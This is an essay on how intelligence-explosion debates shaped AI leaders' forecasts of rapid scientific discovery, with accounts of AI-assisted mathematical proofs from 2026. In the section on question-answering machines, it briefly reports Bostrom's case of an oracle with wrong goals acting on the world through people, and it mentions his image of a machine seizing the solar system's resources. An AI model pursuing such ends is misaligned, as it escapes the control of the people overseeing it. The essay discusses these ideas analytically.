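The same disagreement came up in May 2012, after Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of the institute. LessWrong readers argued in the comments about whether an AI could design self-replicating machines without doing any experiments. The main sceptic, who used the name kalla724, worked on molecular motors, the proteins that carry cargo inside cells.

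kalla724 imagined an AI that wants to change how everybody's brain uses dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. It could analyse the published data millions of times better than any person, but the data would not contain enough information to design the change. The AI could propose excellent experiments, which would then take as long as people take to grow and develop. The same would hold if it wanted to build better hardware for itself. After one or two improvements, it would reach the limits of what anyone had measured. kalla724 added that projects usually run into obstacles that no model had predicted, because nobody knew enough to put them in the model.

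A reader called dlthomas objected that kalla724 had asserted this without showing it. Others thought the necessary facts might already be in print and need only somebody clever enough to combine them. One suggested that there might be an unsolved problem in marine biology whose answer would be obvious to an astronomer. Something like this had happened in 2005, when a team that included an astrophysicist published a way to tell whale sharks apart by their unique patterns of spots. The team used a method astronomers had devised for matching stars in photographs of the sky.

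Another reply to kalla724 raised the question of whether an AI with the nuclear physics of 1950 could have designed a hydrogen bomb without further experiments. The physicists Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found the basic design in early 1951, mostly by thinking and calculating, and the first full-scale device worked in November 1952. But a later version, tested in March 1954, exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Their reasoning was good enough to make a bomb that worked, but not to predict the size of the explosion within a factor of two. An AI might therefore have skipped the tests if it needed only a large explosion, but it could not have tolerated such an error if it needed thousands of tiny parts to fit together.

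One participant, who called himself "Nanodevil's Advocate", asked why an AI could not simulate every atom of its machine. kalla724 replied that precisely simulating a self-copying machine would take decades or centuries, even with a trillion times the power of all existing computers. This estimate was a guess, and precision may not be necessary. Another reader with a background in biology used chess to make this second point. He had once hoped to list every legal position, but found that there were about 10⁶⁸. Later estimates are nearer 5 × 10⁴⁴, which is still far too many for any computer to list. Chess programs beat the best players anyway, because they use rules of thumb. He predicted that people would one day work out how proteins fold in the same way, using approximations rather than modelling each atom. AlphaFold did almost exactly that eight years later, though it learned its approximations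 from laboratory measurements.

Cyan, who had a doctorate in the study of proteins, explained that a random chain of amino acids would usually form "a gummy mess", and that evolution had found the rare chains that fold reliably. Even these sometimes misfold, and the cell destroys those that do. An AI that started from natural proteins would therefore benefit from billions of years of testing, but that testing would help it less the further its designs departed from nature.

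JoshuaZ, another participant in the exchange, wrote that his background in mathematics and computer science made him doubt rapid self-improvement (LessWrong, *All of kalla724's Comments + Replies*). He observed that people who knew neuroscience doubted that an AI could easily manipulate humans, and that chemists were sceptical too. Each group found the steps outside its own field easier to believe. Specialists may underestimate what a different kind of mind could do, but they also know about obstacles that outsiders don't. Yudkowsky had relied on Drexler for nanotechnology in 1998, so his forecast could have missed such obstacles.

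### How much better thinking is worth

In November and December 2008, a few weeks after Kelly's essay, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to their argument on the blog they shared. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, published the exchange in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is a comic-book word for the sudden growth of one AI from modest ability to enormous power. They disagreed mainly about whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, but their answers also depended on where they thought useful knowledge comes from.

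Hanson thought that useful knowledge comes mostly in small pieces, which many people find in many places and share. He compared minds with cities. A good city results from countless improvements to its streets, shops, pipes and laws, and nobody expects a planner to discover the secret of cities and build one that outgrows all the others. He also sympathised with Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky had once called the best existing example of a seed AI. Lenat had concluded that Eurisko stopped making progress because it knew too little. He then spent decades having people type everyday facts into another program, called Cyc. If most of a mind's power lies in such details, an AI alone in a basement could not easily gain that power by thinking.

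Yudkowsky answered that the design of a mind matters more than its stock of facts. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, but chimpanzees do no science. He thought a fairly small change in design had made this enormous difference, and further changes might do the same. Hanson thought that people had pulled ahead mainly because they could copy one another's discoveries. Both explanations fit the difference between the species, because people think better than chimpanzees and also learn more from others. The comparison therefore can't show how much an AI could discover with better thinking and no new observations.

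In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Goertzel and another AI researcher, Richard Loosemore, listed the pace of experiments among the things that might prevent an intelligence explosion, by which they meant a thousand years of new science and technology in one year. But they doubted that experiments would have to stay as slow as they were, because a more intelligent researcher might find quicker methods and run many tests in parallel.

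Their standard is very demanding, however. At a thousand times the speed, the ten-year project would have to finish in less than four days. Even if the thinking took no time, its four years of experiments would have to run about 400 times faster. Some laboratory tests might be sped up that much. But for a whole civilisation to advance a thousand years in one, almost every important field would need a similar speedup, or progress would have to shift to the fields where one was possible.

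In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute measurable. He asked how much a mind gains by working to make itself larger, faster or better designed. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of the same size, growth takes off like a nuclear chain reaction, and otherwise it dies down. He wanted each side to write down the curve it assumed for these gains, so that others could check it against the history of evolution, computer chips and chess programs. He also reused the institute's calculation about Socrates, asking whether anyone would still expect the next generation of chips to take a year and a half if engineers could do as many centuries of thinking as have passed since Socrates in less than a day.

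Probably not, but the answer depends on how well thinking can stand in for the rest of the work. In the ten-year project it can't do so at all, which is why the gain stops at 2.5. Economists often use another formula, in which more of one ingredient can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Let T be the amount of thinking done in a year, E the amount of experimenting, and R the resulting rate of discovery, with all three equal to 1 at the start:

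R = T⁰·⁶ × E⁰·⁴

If T rises a thousandfold and E stays the same, discovery becomes about 63 times faster. A millionfold rise makes it about 4,000 times faster, and the speedup has no ceiling. The exponents are only illustrative, but the two formulas give very different results for the same split between thinking and experiments. Kelly's examples fit the first formula, and Yudkowsky's expectations fit the second.

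The history of drug research seems to fit the first formula better. Between 1950 and 2010, computing became billions of times cheaper, yet each new drug cost more than the last because companies still had to test it on patients. But those computers could only calculate, and Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 1998 that the speed of a machine that can't think doesn't show how fast a thinking machine would be. In 2013 there was still no thinking machine to test this.

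## How the expectation passed to AI companies, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought these ideas to readers well beyond the mailing lists with *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he applied the methods of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic thought, without aiming for deep originality. Ten years later, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly predicting cures for most diseases and the completion of physics.

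### Machines that only answer questions

*Danger Ahead With AI* (Wilks, 2019) lists Bostrom's three ways for a mind to be superintelligent as speed, collectivity and quality. The early writers had discussed all three. Yudkowsky's four-year sum was about faster minds, Solomonoff's equations about a larger community of minds, and Vinge's "strong superhumanity" about better minds.

Bostrom's "oracle", a machine that only answers questions, is the design closest to the early hopes for science. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues long-range aims on its own. Katja Grace, who worked with FHI researchers on AI forecasting, summarised Bostrom's chapter on these designs in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), part of an online reading group. An oracle looks safer because people decide what to do with its answers. But its owner might misuse them, and Bostrom thought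 that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build the other kinds too.

He argued that even an oracle with the wrong goals could be useful if people asked it questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Many proof questions are like this. For an observation question, an oracle can at most propose an experiment for people to carry out. If they carried out whatever it proposed, it would be acting on the world through them, much as a genie does. Yudkowsky had objected earlier that an oracle needs goals anyway, because it has to decide what to think about and how to acquire knowledge.

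Bostrom also suggested that people leave some of the "eternal questions" of philosophy and mathematics to better minds later, and work now on making the arrival of superintelligence go well. He argued that if somebody would have made a discovery later anyway, the first discoverer's contribution is only that people have it sooner. A mathematician who spends ten years on a theorem that a machine would prove soon afterwards therefore contributes very little.

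The advice is reasonable for proof questions if superintelligence is coming, but weaker for observation questions, because even a better mind would have to wait for the results. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2044 would have had good reason to start a thirty-year study of ageing in 2014, so that the data would be ready.

Bostrom extended the idea to questions of value. When he was young, Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to find an objective good. He later proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a procedure in which the machine works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Bostrom discussed it at length, and a reader in Grace's group pointed out that it might work even if the machine's makers were mistaken about human values. The procedure turns part of a value question into a factual question about people, but nobody knows whether better-informed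 people would agree with each other.

Kevin Kelly rejected Bostrom's picture of intelligence as a line running from small animals to geniuses. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he pointed to squirrels, which by his account remember where they put thousands of acorns, and concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because minds differ in many ways at once. This does not refute Bostrom's definition, because a machine that outdid people at nearly every task would be superintelligent even if nobody could put the tasks on one scale.

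### People, money and books

Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom had known Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg from the Extropian list, and that he hired Sandberg and later Drexler at FHI. Two younger researchers, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, spent time there before they helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. AI companies now use this method in all the major language models. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also visited FHI.

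Money also connected the groups. Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and that Thiel's firm then helped fund DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who occasionally visited FHI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Open Philanthropy was FHI's biggest donor, also took part.

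There is also direct evidence that founders of AI companies read this work. Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Elon Musk praised it publicly and became a donor to FHI. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Legg has traced his forecasts to a book by Kurzweil that he read in about 2001.

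None of this shows that the leaders took their predictions about science from the lists. Altman recommended Bostrom's book for its warnings. Hassabis has told interviewers that as a boy he read about the search for a final theory of physics and wondered whether physicists needed a better tool for thinking. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, kept his distance from the older literature. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he complained that the few people who discussed radical AI futures did so in a tone that was too "sci-fi". He also mentioned that he had been an early donor to GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky's organisation.

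### What the leaders have promised

Hassabis long described DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence first and then using it to solve everything else. Yudkowsky had given much the same advice to Extropians who were working on life extension or nanotechnology. But DeepMind started on scientific problems before it had solved intelligence. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its work on science, describes a search for "root node" problems, whose solutions open up many others. Protein structure was one of these problems, and a specialised program was enough to solve it.

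Hassabis has called that achievement "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", a remark that Blekhman quotes and disputes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. The figure comes from multiplying 200 million predicted structures by the five years that a student might need to measure one. But no laboratory would have spent five years on each of them, and the structures were predicted, not measured. The figure estimates how long the work would have taken with the old method, which is a poor measure of how much biology advanced. Blekhman compares the enthusiasm to earlier hopes for computers, whose effect on productivity took a long time to appear.

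According to Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*, Hassabis told *Fortune* in February 2026 that a "new golden era of discovery" would arrive in 10 to 15 years. Most of the early writers gave shorter timelines.

Musk set the broadest aim when he launched xAI in July 2023 with the stated purpose of understanding the true nature of the universe. He also presented this as a safety measure, arguing that a machine curious about the universe would find people interesting and want to keep them. Like the young Yudkowsky, he expected good behaviour to follow from the pursuit of truth. But interest in something does not guarantee treating it well, since biologists find mice very interesting and still harm some of them in experiments. In July 2025 Musk gave a deadline that was easy to check, which most of the early writers had not done, when he said that xAI's model Grok might discover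 new physics the following year and almost certainly would within two years.

Altman made a larger claim in 2024, when he predicted "astounding triumphs" that included fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" (quoted in MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?*, 2026). In September 2025 he asked the physicist David Deutsch, who doubted that language models could think as people do, whether he would change his mind if a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity and explained how and why it had done so. Deutsch agreed that he would. Such an explanation would be good evidence that the machine could think, but not that its theory was true.

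Amodei is much less hopeful about particle physics. He notes that physicists already have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. CERN does not expect the proposed successor to its Large Hadron Collider to start before the mid-2040s. A superintelligence might find an experiment that needs no giant machine, but Altman gave no reason to think such an experiment exists for every open question in physics.

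All four men have led companies that need enormous sums from investors. Predictions that AI will cure diseases help these companies raise money and recruit scientists, and make strict regulation look harmful. Amodei acknowledged that companies praising the benefits of AI can sound like propagandists, and wrote that too much "talking your book", or promoting what one has a stake in, is bad for the soul. His claims about the limits of AI deserve somewhat more trust than his claims about its benefits because he has less commercial reason to make them, although admitting some limits also makes his remaining promises more persuasive.

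### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei has worked in the field he writes about most. He has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and did research at Stanford's medical school, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*. His essay covers the first five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to direct laboratories through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and used the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses the dangers.

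He rejected two extreme views. One is that such a system would solve every scientific problem within seconds or days, which he identified with "the Singularity". The other is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that better minds would add very little. To work out what lies between them, he borrowed an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are of little use when it has run out of planes. In the same way, the "marginal returns to intelligence" are the extra progress that comes from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. If R is the rate of progress, I the amount of intelligence and F all the other ingredients, the marginal return is

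∂R/∂I, with F held fixed

It can be large in one field and almost zero in another, so a single answer for the whole of science makes no sense.

Amodei named five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Particle physics is his example.
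- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a starting measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every bit that a computer erases costs a minimum of energy.

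He expected all of these except physical law to weaken with time. For instance, an AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help make trials less bureaucratic. He therefore expected intelligence to achieve less at first than its admirers hope, and more later.

His central forecast for biology was that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He reasoned that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thought AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. He gave the example of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists adapted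 for gene editing about 25 years after discovering it.

The CRISPR example is weaker than he suggested. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed strange repeating DNA in a bacterium, but nobody knew that it belonged to an immune system. In 2005 several groups found that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses, which required far bigger databases than existed in 1987. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the system defends bacteria against viruses. A better mind would surely have saved some years, but part of the delay came from waiting for data. The repeated success of a few researchers is also ambiguous evidence, since a scientist who has made one great discovery gets more money and better students for the next.

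Why not a hundred years of biology in one? Amodei answered that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and that experiments have delays and need several attempts. Suppose the longest chain of dependent discoveries has d links, each link takes r rounds of experiment, and a round lasts t years. However many researchers there are, the work takes at least

d × r × t years

A chain of five links, with three six-month rounds for each link, takes seven and a half years. A thousand such chains could run in parallel in that time, but to finish even one in a year, researchers would have to complete each round in about three and a half weeks. This is why Amodei could be open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, yet very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one.

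In the discussion collected in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader objected that Amodei seemed to assume, without argument, that AI would stay slightly above the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei had already answered in a footnote that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. Whether he is right depends on how many rounds of experiment a much smarter AI could avoid. If it needed one round for each discovery instead of three, the chain would take two and a half years.

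Better science could greatly shorten clinical trials. Many drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Amodei cited the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. But those trials also went quickly because the disease was spreading so fast that enough unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months to show the difference.

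Ageing research has no such shortcut, and Amodei said it would need biological measures of ageing that stay accurate even when people design treatments to improve them. He still listed a doubling of the human lifespan, to 150, among the results to expect, and called it "on trend" because life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He acknowledged that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths. Life expectancy at 65 in the United States rose by only about six years over the century, so the trend gives little support for a lifespan of 150.

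Amodei was less confident about the economy and politics, where human constraints matter most. He thought that roughly half of the health benefits might reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but only with great effort. Few of the early writers had asked how long benefits would take to reach poor countries.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the main opposing view in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously but over decades. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide the process into four stages: a new method, a product that uses it, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of whole organisations. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. In *Arvind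 Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that he expects the effects over decades, not months or years, because so many things have to go right.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why they did not expect self-improving AI to change this. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They gave the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast.

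Narayanan and Kapoor see a further problem in the competition among researchers. If everybody uses AI to write more papers and grant applications, the competition gets fiercer but knowledge may not grow any faster. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they suggest that AI might even hold science back. A reader quoted in *How AI Could Slow Scientific Progress* replied that they were describing the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders were predicting what very different machines would do. That is a fair point about the forecasts, but better machines would not end the competition for grants and journal space.

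Their argument applies more to using discoveries than to making them. A theorem is settled once people have checked the proof, even if no company ever uses it. But nobody knows whether a drug works until hospitals and patients have taken part in a trial, so in medicine slow institutions can also keep the scientific question open.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They think people owe their abilities mainly to tools, including AI, so the useful comparison is between a machine and people with good tools. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from missing information and chance. The writer Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that forecasting skill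 comes from training and data, not biology. This is a good answer to the point about evolution, but it makes their prediction harder to test. If the human team can use improving software, a tie could mean that forecasting has a limit or that both sides have good software.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless that happens. In August, in an essay they list in *At a glance*, he and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

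### The case for much faster discovery

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual effects today do not guarantee gradual effects later. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes a debate in which Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a similar point to Kapoor. Lifland granted that Kapoor's slow path was plausible, but thought it more likely that an AI able to do any remote job, far faster than a person, would arrive soon. Electricity did not do the research that improved it. If AI does the research, past technologies may be a poor guide to its effects, as Yudkowsky told Hanson in 1998.

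Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases his expectation on recent results. His 2026 newsletter lists a model passing the bar exam in March 2023, a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, gold a year later, contributions to new proofs, and then a model that found previously unknown flaws in software. He asks readers to feel the future that the list implies. Progress has been very fast, but every item is a test, a proof or a piece of code, which people or computers can check without waiting for anything to grow. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the wider problem that the tasks easiest to measure tend to be the least like complicated professional work.

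In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025) estimated the gains field by field. He guessed that thinking and routine mathematical work make up 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics. By Amdahl's law, that allows at most a tenfold speedup, or a decade of progress in a year. This matches Amodei's forecast for biology, even though mathematics needs no laboratory. Either Duraisamy was too cautious about mathematics or Amodei was too hopeful about biology, unless human limits slow mathematics more than work with living cells slows biology.

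The economist Noah Smith has a more original argument for rapid discovery. In late October 2026, Smith (2026) recalled in *A golden age of science is coming* that a few years earlier many researchers had thought science was slowing because people had already made the easy discoveries. He now expects AI to do things that human researchers cannot do even in groups. He had explained why in March, in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*. He argued that people look for laws short enough to write down and teach to one another, such as the conservation of momentum, but that nature may also contain stable, useful patterns too complicated for anyone to understand. Language is an example, since engineers built machines that use it without finding simple laws for it. AI could therefore easily make some discoveries that are out of reach for people.

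If Smith is right, the slowdown that Hanson worried about in 1998 comes partly from the limits of human brains. But complicated patterns usually take more data to find than simple ones. AlphaFold needed decades of measurements, and language models needed much of what people have written. Smith accepts that where data are sparse, both AI and people will struggle to do more than propose conjectures and ways to gather more data.

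Short laws also have an advantage over good predictions, because they can point scientists to things nobody has observed. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (2026) gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of rules about electricity and magnetism with a few equations. The equations implied waves that nobody had detected, and these later made radio possible. A machine trained on the measurements of Maxwell's day might have predicted them all without giving anybody a reason to look for the waves.

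## What AI has settled by the end of 2026

The AI systems of 2026 are not the superintelligence that the early writers described. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still well behind them at others. The record up to December 2026 therefore can't show what a superintelligence would be unable to do, but it does show that questions that call for a proof have been by far the easiest to settle by machine thinking.

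### Three famous problems

Bernhard Riemann, whose curved geometry Einstein later used, proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates the number at about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If π(x) is the true number of primes up to x and li(x) is the estimate, the hypothesis amounts to the claim that

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

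for every x from 2,657 upwards. At a million, this limit on the error is about 550.

Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that all the important zeros of a function called zeta lie on a single line. By 2021 they had checked more than twelve trillion zeros by computer and found every one on the line. Such checking cannot prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros. The estimate li(x) shows why mathematicians distrust long runs of examples. It is too high for every large x that anyone has tried, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it eventually becomes too low.

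AI systems reached the answer in stages. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude produced a weaker result as a by-product. In October, an OpenAI model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, compared with 1/2 in the full hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* calls this a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". It limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly the 7/8 power of x. For x = 10²⁴, that limit is about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis gives about 10¹², which is a billion times smaller.

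On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He chose the direction while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and Claude far surpassed him in the final stages, the article says. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that all 175,187 files passed, that the theorem matched Riemann's hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions. They also ran it through several independent checking programs. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

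In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. After the proof, Yudkowsky described it as the result people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerous AI. A week before the proof, forecasters had put the date at 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

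Almost every mathematician already believed the Riemann hypothesis, but experts disagreed about the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Imagine a network of points joined by lines. Each point must get one of k colours, and each line has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find: try each colour at one point and follow the lines. Khot's conjecture concerns networks in which a colouring can obey nearly all of them. It states that for any small numbers ε and δ there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish

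- networks in which some colouring obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules, from
- networks in which no colouring obeys more than a fraction δ.

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP. Researchers had already worked out consequences of the conjecture. One concerns splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from 1995 always gets at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Some experts had doubted the conjecture, partly because three computer scientists found a surprisingly fast method for solving such colouring puzzles in 2010. OpenAI's model proved it in October 2026, and the company released a version of the proof for Lean. In his post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked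 on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction completely new.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, and researchers had found methods that take about 1.31ⁿ. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some c greater than 1, every method needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case.

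On 16 October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a method whose running time eventually beats cⁿ for every c above 1, and Lean verified it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper does, but still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara estimated that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

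A method can be faster than every exponential and still be too slow to use. For example, 2 to the power n/log₂n eventually grows more slowly than any exponential, but with a thousand variables it is about 10³⁰ steps. That is far fewer than the 10¹¹⁷ steps for 1.31ⁿ, but no computer could finish either. The refutation also does not settle whether P equals NP, which was still an open question in late November. Proving that they are equal would require a method whose running time is at most a fixed power of n. If P did equal NP, the Unique Games Conjecture would remain true but would no longer show that any problem is difficult, because NP-hard problems such as the colouring puzzle would have fast solutions. Even so, AI systems had answered in a few weeks several questions of the kind that Nielsen described as open in 1998.

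### Four thousand attempts

OpenAI published the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October in a release of 722 manuscripts. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to resolve each problem even if it was open. The model solved or made partial progress on 372 problems, about 9 percent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot at the time.

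A success rate of 9 percent is remarkably high for research problems, many of which had defeated specialists for decades. But the model produced nothing worth publishing on the other 91 percent, at least with so little effort. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thought OpenAI should also publish the list of failures, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The list would help people judge whether the solved problems had something in common. If most needed only a new combination of known methods, for instance, it would be risky to assume the model could also solve problems that need a new theory.

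OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen more. None of the three withdrawn had a Lean proof. About 42 percent of the main results did at the time of the release, and Sutherland expected most of the others to be right or repairable, but also expected some serious mistakes. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and considered seven relevant. Only one of those seven had been verified in Lean.

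Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, studied how the model reached its result on the Riemann zeta function. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, he describes a proof built largely from ideas that people had "toyed with" but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. This supports Yudkowsky's old claim that people overlook much of what they already know. Keating's first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was that it used completely different ideas.

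### Answers hidden in existing data

The record on analysis questions is more mixed. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that he had missed. The announcement embarrassed OpenAI, but searching the literature this well is useful, and it is close to what Good and Solomonoff had hoped for from machines with access to an enormous memory.

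A better-known case comes from microbiology. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. The DNA makes its own protein shell but also needs a tail to enter a bacterium, and the group discovered that it takes tails from many kinds of virus. In early 2025, before publishing this, they put the question to Google's "AI co-scientist", a group of language models that propose and criticise hypotheses. Two days later, it gave the same explanation as its first hypothesis. Penadés then realised that the necessary facts were already scattered across several published papers, including one by his own group that mentioned shells and tails. The system had combined them impressively, but Penadés could recognise the right answer only because he had done the experiments.

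Very few of the Dead Sea Scrolls carry a date, so scholars estimate their age from the handwriting and have long disagreed. In June 2025 Mladen Popović of the University of Groningen and his colleagues published a program called Enoch, trained on 24 manuscripts with reliable radiocarbon dates. Its estimates differed from those dates by about 30 years on average. The team ran it on 135 undated manuscripts, and specialists judged 79 percent of the results realistic. Many scrolls came out older than scholars had thought. This is a real contribution to the dispute, but it required new data. The team had to cut samples from the scrolls for radiocarbon dating before they could train the program.

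In the same month, Michael Janssen of Radboud University and his colleagues published an analysis of the radio signals used to make the first pictures of black holes. They trained a neural network on about a million simulated observations, far more than earlier teams had used, and applied it to measurements from 2017. The network can only match measurements to the kinds of black holes that people know how to simulate. The team concluded that the black hole at the centre of our galaxy spins nearly as fast as possible, with its axis pointing almost at Earth. Reinhard Genzel, who shared a Nobel Prize for studying that black hole, liked the approach but worried that the measurements might be too poor to support the result.

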